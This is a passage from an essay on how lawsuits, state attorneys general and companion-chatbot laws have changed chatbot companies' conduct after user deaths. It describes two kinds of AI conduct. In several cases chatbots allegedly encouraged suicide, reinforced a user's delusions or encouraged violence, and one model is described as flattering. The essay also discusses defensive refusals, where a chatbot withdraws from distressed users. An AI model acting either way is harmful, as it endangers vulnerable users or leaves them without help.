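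An owner who fears for her job may also make the chatbot worse. She will be named as responsible if a user dies after a long conversation, but nobody is likely to find out if a user receives a hotline number, feels dismissed and never confides in anyone again. Her safest course would be to have the chatbot refuse to discuss the subject. Doctors face a similar temptation. In 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania, where lawsuits were frequent, and 93 per cent admitted to practising defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests or avoiding risky patients.

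A lab can reduce this temptation by judging the owner on the steps she took, not on whether a death occurred. It can also hold her responsible when the chatbot abandons a user. Clinicians would read a sample of conversations in which the chatbot withdrew and a sample in which it went too far, and she would answer for both. If users had agreed to be contacted, she could ask some of those who logged off after receiving a hotline number whether they called it and whether anyone picked up.

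## Which outside pressures have changed what labs do?

A lab that takes on these duties voluntarily can drop them when they start to cost money. Families, journalists, legislators and state officials have therefore tried to change chatbots from outside. Companies have changed their products many times since 2023, sometimes within days of a death becoming public. But several pressures usually came at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a given change.

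### What companies changed, and when

| Date | What the company did | What came just before | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Chai added a crisis message to risky conversations | Press reports of Pierre's death in Belgium | The founders' own alarm; the message was cheap to add |
| October 22, 2024 | Character.AI announced better detection of talk about self-harm, reminders of time spent and clearer disclaimers | Megan Garcia sued that day over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer | The company had probably begun the work earlier |
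| December 2024 | Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s | Two Texas families sued | It had already promised changes for minors in October |
| August 2025 | Meta said its chatbots would stop discussing suicide or romance with teenagers | Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules, and a senator opened an investigation | The Raines' suit against OpenAI drew attention to the whole industry |
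| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launched parental controls | The Raines sued, a federal agency opened an inquiry and the Senate held a hearing | California's legislature had just passed a chatbot law |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s | More families sued, California's governor signed the law, and two senators proposed a ban | Minors were a small share of its users |
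| January 2026 | OpenAI began estimating users' ages | Seven more suits in November; California's law took effect | OpenAI also wanted to offer sexual content to adults |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A California judge joined twelve suits together | Few users still chose the model |
| By February 26, 2026 | OpenAI lowered its threshold for telling the police about a user | The Tumbler Ridge shooting; Canadian ministers threatened new laws | The staff's own horror at the shooting |

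Chai and Meta changed their chatbots after press reports, apparently before any family had sued either company over a chatbot death. A death that stayed private seems to have had much less effect. Sewell died in February 2024, and Character.AI announced its changes eight months later, on the day his mother sued. The company may not have known about his death until her lawyers got in touch. If so, the suit mattered partly because the company learned of the death through it.

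OpenAI said on September 2, 2025 that it would build parental controls, a week after the Raines sued. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, opened its inquiry on September 11, and Matthew Raine testified to the Senate on September 16. Both events came too late to explain OpenAI's decision to build the controls, though they may have hurried the launch. The lawsuit and the news coverage of it began on the same day, so we can't use the dates to separate their effects.

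Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors was the most drastic change. The company announced it on October 29, 2025, sixteen days after California's governor signed the new law and one day after the senators proposed their ban. California's law did not require anything so strict. Perhaps the company expected harsher laws, or its lawyers wanted to avoid more cases involving 14-year-olds. The company was also giving up fairly little, since it said fewer than a tenth of its users had reported being under 18.

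OpenAI's age checks had a commercial purpose as well as a protective one. Altman had announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults, which required a way to tell who was an adult.

These changes may not have protected the users they were meant for. Parental controls, for example, are of little use if parents see no reason to turn them on. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on April 22, 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI launched parental controls. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. OpenAI is contesting the group of cases that includes his. According to Focal News, his father told reporters that the family had never worried about the chatbot.

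### Suits by families

Most of the families accuse the companies of negligence. They have to show that the company owed reasonable care, failed to take it, and so helped cause the harm. This is the legal claim closest to ordinary blame, because a careful company isn't liable even if somebody dies. It also raises the same dispute about foresight. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that it failed to rescue particular victims, but a weaker one to the charge that ChatGPT should not have encouraged anybody to commit violence.

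Most of the families also claim strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. The usual justification is that the maker can spread the cost over all its customers, and will look harder for defects if it has to pay for them. A company can therefore owe a family money without deserving blame. But strict liability covers products, and courts have typically viewed software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out.

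Garcia v. Character Technologies was the first important test of these claims. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI argued that the Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech, that its app was a service, and that Garcia had identified no legal duty the company had broken. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and said she was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage.

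Accounts of the ruling disagree about the second argument. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* says the judge found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. Each is partly right, because Conway treated the app as a product for complaints about its design but not for complaints about the ideas expressed in it, and she was deciding only whether the case could go on. Her distinction also makes moral sense, since the makers chose the design but not the individual sentences.

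In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states, on terms they did not disclose, so no court decided whether the app was defective or had contributed to Sewell's death.

Most of the families suing OpenAI have cases in the California courts. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve cases as No. 5431. OpenAI supported the move. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, opposed it. Adams's son killed her in August 2025 after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, so the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait for everyone else. But the families can now share the cost of searching OpenAI's records, which their lawyers expect to total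 terabytes.

By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. No case over a chatbot user's death is publicly known to have gone to trial. According to Mondaq, the court in the Raine case had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death.

A lawsuit can still put pressure on a company long before trial. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* explains that even a company with a winning legal argument may first have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments. It may then settle because juries are unpredictable, even if it thinks it would probably win. Those documents could be more useful than a verdict to people trying to work out who was to blame.

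The families also name Altman personally. Running a company does not usually make an executive liable for its wrongs, so they have to show that he took part in them, for instance by moving up a launch. The moral test is similar. Companies usually cover their executives' legal costs and often their settlements, so a personal suit may cost an executive very little money. Having to explain his decisions under oath may affect him more.

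### State attorneys general

States can sue AI companies, as users' relatives can. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, after widening an existing investigation of the company to include possible crimes, according to Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* describes an 83-page complaint with ten claims, including that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community as a whole.

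The two sides then argued for more than two months over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to a federal court in July, arguing that a claim about children's data depended on federal law. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary order to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). No ruling on that request has been reported.

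On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed suits of their own. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

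These suits treat the company as a seller that misled its customers. A state can generally win such a case without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death, which avoids the hardest question in the families' cases. A victory for the states would therefore not establish who was responsible for Adam Raine's death or anyone else's.

No state has yet won against OpenAI, but New Mexico has won against Meta over its social media. A jury imposed a penalty of $375 million, and in August 2026 the state won an order for another $567 million to remedy a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware. The total is $942 million for a state of about two million people. Nine awards of that size would total about $8.5 billion, a significant sum even for a very rich lab.

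### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators can assign duties before anyone has died. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. The chatbot's operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if they might be misled, and have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps against sexually explicit material. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

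The law assigns these forward-looking duties to the deployer, so in the Belgian case Chai would have had them, not EleutherAI. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and a reminder every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

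Another California law, which took effect in January 2026, bars companies from arguing in court that they are not liable because their AI acted autonomously, though it does not settle whether responsibility gaps exist. In April 2026, a Senate committee unanimously sent the GUARD Act, a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors, to the full Senate.

California will also require companies to publish their procedures and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This requirement doesn't assign blame, but it creates a record of what a company knew. The number of referrals is a poor measure, however, because a company could report many referrals like those Adam Raine received without having helped anyone. A count of conversations in which the chatbot broke the company's own rules on suicide would be more useful and more embarrassing to the company.

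### Does the threat of damages make people careful?

Courts award damages partly in the hope that people who have to pay for harm will take more care to prevent it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on doctors. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of whether care is better where doctors face a greater risk of being sued. Of 20 studies of deaths outside maternity care, 15 found no link with that risk and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

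Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) reached a different result in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*. They studied five American states that capped damages for pain and suffering in the 2000s. Preventable hospital complications gradually became more common there than in states without new caps, as we would expect if fear of lawsuits had been making hospitals more careful.

Lawsuits can also improve safety by providing information. In the 1980s American anaesthetists, who were paying very high insurance premiums, began studying the files of finished lawsuits. Many patients had been injured because nobody noticed in time that they were not getting enough oxygen, so the profession adopted standards for monitoring patients' oxygen. Deaths under anaesthetic fell a great deal, though better drugs and equipment also helped. Chatbot companies could study transcripts from lawsuits in the same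 way, if they were willing to share them.

The evidence on product liability is no more encouraging than Mello's review. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that liability has done little to make widely sold products safer, because regulators and the fear of losing customers already make companies careful. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) estimates that American states' limits on lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, possibly because medicines and safety equipment became cheaper. States that limit lawsuits differ from other states in many ways, so the limits may not have caused all of that reduction.

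These findings may not apply to chatbots. A doctor's insurer usually pays when a patient wins a lawsuit, and her premium often depends more on her specialty than on her own record, so a lawsuit costs her less than it seems to. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that insurers were reluctant to cover OpenAI against the largest claims, which would leave the company to pay more of the cost itself. Polinsky and Shavell's argument also depends on pressure from regulators and customers, but chatbots have had few rules until recently, and many customers liked the flattering model. Liability may therefore be needed more for chatbots than for cars, but nobody has yet measured its effect on a lab.

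### When the company runs out of money

The threat of damages works only on a company that can pay them. Shavell set out the difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would cut the chance of a $100 million award from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. For a rich company, the expected saving is

0.02 × $100 million = $2 million,

so the safeguard is worth buying. A company with only $30 million can't lose more than that, so its expected saving is

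0.02 × $30 million = $600,000,

and it does better financially to go without. The danger to users is the same in both cases.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, blaming high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company can keep operating while it deals with its debts, and most private suits against it are automatically paused. States can generally continue cases meant to protect the public, such as the one Kentucky brought against Character.AI in January, but they cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy. Secured lenders come first when the court divides what is left, and people with injury claims usually come near the end, ahead of the shareholders.

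Disney at first agreed to buy some of Character.ai's assets for $20 million. In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid is less than a tenth of the jury penalty in New Mexico. A buyer in such a sale usually takes the business free of most earlier claims, so the chatbots can keep operating while the claims stay with what remains of the old company.

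Much more money had passed through Character.AI earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Google had paid about $2.7 billion in that August's deal, which brought the founders back to Google, and much of the money went to buy out shareholders. Garcia sued two months after the deal. Families who had settled by January 2026 probably had lucky timing, at least if the companies had paid them by October.

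Forty-two attorneys general objected to Character.AI's sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company says the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. That protects children's privacy, but somebody should keep the transcripts that a family might need to find out why a child died.

A family can sometimes sue the developer's richer partner, and Conway had allowed Garcia's claims against Google to continue. Such suits can also drive suppliers away. When Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material in them. DuPont won nearly all the cases but stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that inventors then produced far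 fewer new implants. A group like EleutherAI might similarly stop releasing models if it were liable for harm caused by every company that used them. Requiring the makers of companion apps to carry insurance would protect families without discouraging such releases, though it might drive small companies out of business.

### What lawsuits could make worse

Fear of lawsuits can push a whole lab towards the same defensive refusals as an owner who fears for her job. In *Defensive Medicine*, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) measured this kind of caution among doctors by comparing American soldiers on active duty, who could not sue over their treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who could. Hospital spending was about 5 per cent lower for patients who couldn't sue, and the study found no measurable harm to them, so some of what doctors do for fear of lawsuits seems to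 be useless. A chatbot's defensive refusals could actually harm users, and it would be very hard for a family to sue over a conversation that the chatbot refused to have.

Lawsuits can drive a useful product off the market. After parents sued over injuries they attributed to the whooping cough vaccine, only one company was still supplying it in the United States by the end of 1984. Congress responded with a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates families without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. Labs could pay into a similar fund for each user. It would pay families sooner than a trial would, but it would not reveal who had made the decisions, and its administrators would have to determine which deaths a chatbot had contributed to.

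A company may also decide that it is legally safer not to monitor what users write. The Raines can cite their son's flagged messages only because OpenAI scored them. Internet companies faced the same problem in the 1990s. In 1995, a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it screened its message boards, although another court had cleared CompuServe, which did not screen. Congress changed the rule a year later, partly so that companies would not be punished for screening. If courts treated a failure to monitor as negligence, companies would have much less reason to avoid it.

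The Garcia settlement shows the danger that companies will pay for silence. The families are entitled to accept, and it would be wrong to ask a grieving mother to endure a trial for other people's benefit. But outsiders lost a chance to learn what Character.AI's staff had known. Joanna Schwartz's *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013) is mildly reassuring, because many of the hospital staff she surveyed used lawsuits to find safety problems they had missed. A company can therefore learn from a case it settles quietly, even if its competitors cannot. States could let families keep the sum private while forbidding agreements that hide a danger to other users, as Florida law has tried to do since 1990.

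### Which pressure has the best evidence behind it?

The evidence is strongest that labs respond to publicity about a particular death or document. Chai and Meta acted after press reports, and OpenAI changed its rules on calling the police within sixteen days of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, before the victims' families sued. But publicity can be unfair, and it fades. It also encourages companies to make changes they can announce, such as a new setting for parents, rather than changes to how they train models.

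Lawsuits by families rank a close second among these pressures. Character.AI and OpenAI both announced changes on the day they were sued or within a week. The suits always brought publicity, so their separate effect is uncertain, and the studies of doctors and manufacturers give only weak reason to expect a large one. But lawsuits can force a company to hand over its records, which newspapers cannot do. If the coordinated cases make OpenAI's internal messages public, that disclosure may improve safety more than the damages do.

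I would rank statutes third, even though only they specify what a company must do. Character.AI's ban for minors came soon after California's law but went well beyond it, and most of the other changes in the table were under way before any chatbot law took effect. The first yearly reports in California may show whether companies are doing more than the law requires.

The state suits against OpenAI are too recent to have had a visible effect. New Mexico's success against Meta is a reason to take them seriously, and states can seek far larger sums than a single family can.

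There is least evidence that suing executives by name or imposing liability without fault changes what labs do. OpenAI made its changes while Altman was a defendant, but nothing shows that he would have acted differently if the families had sued only the company. No court has yet made a lab pay for a user's death when its staff had taken reasonable care.
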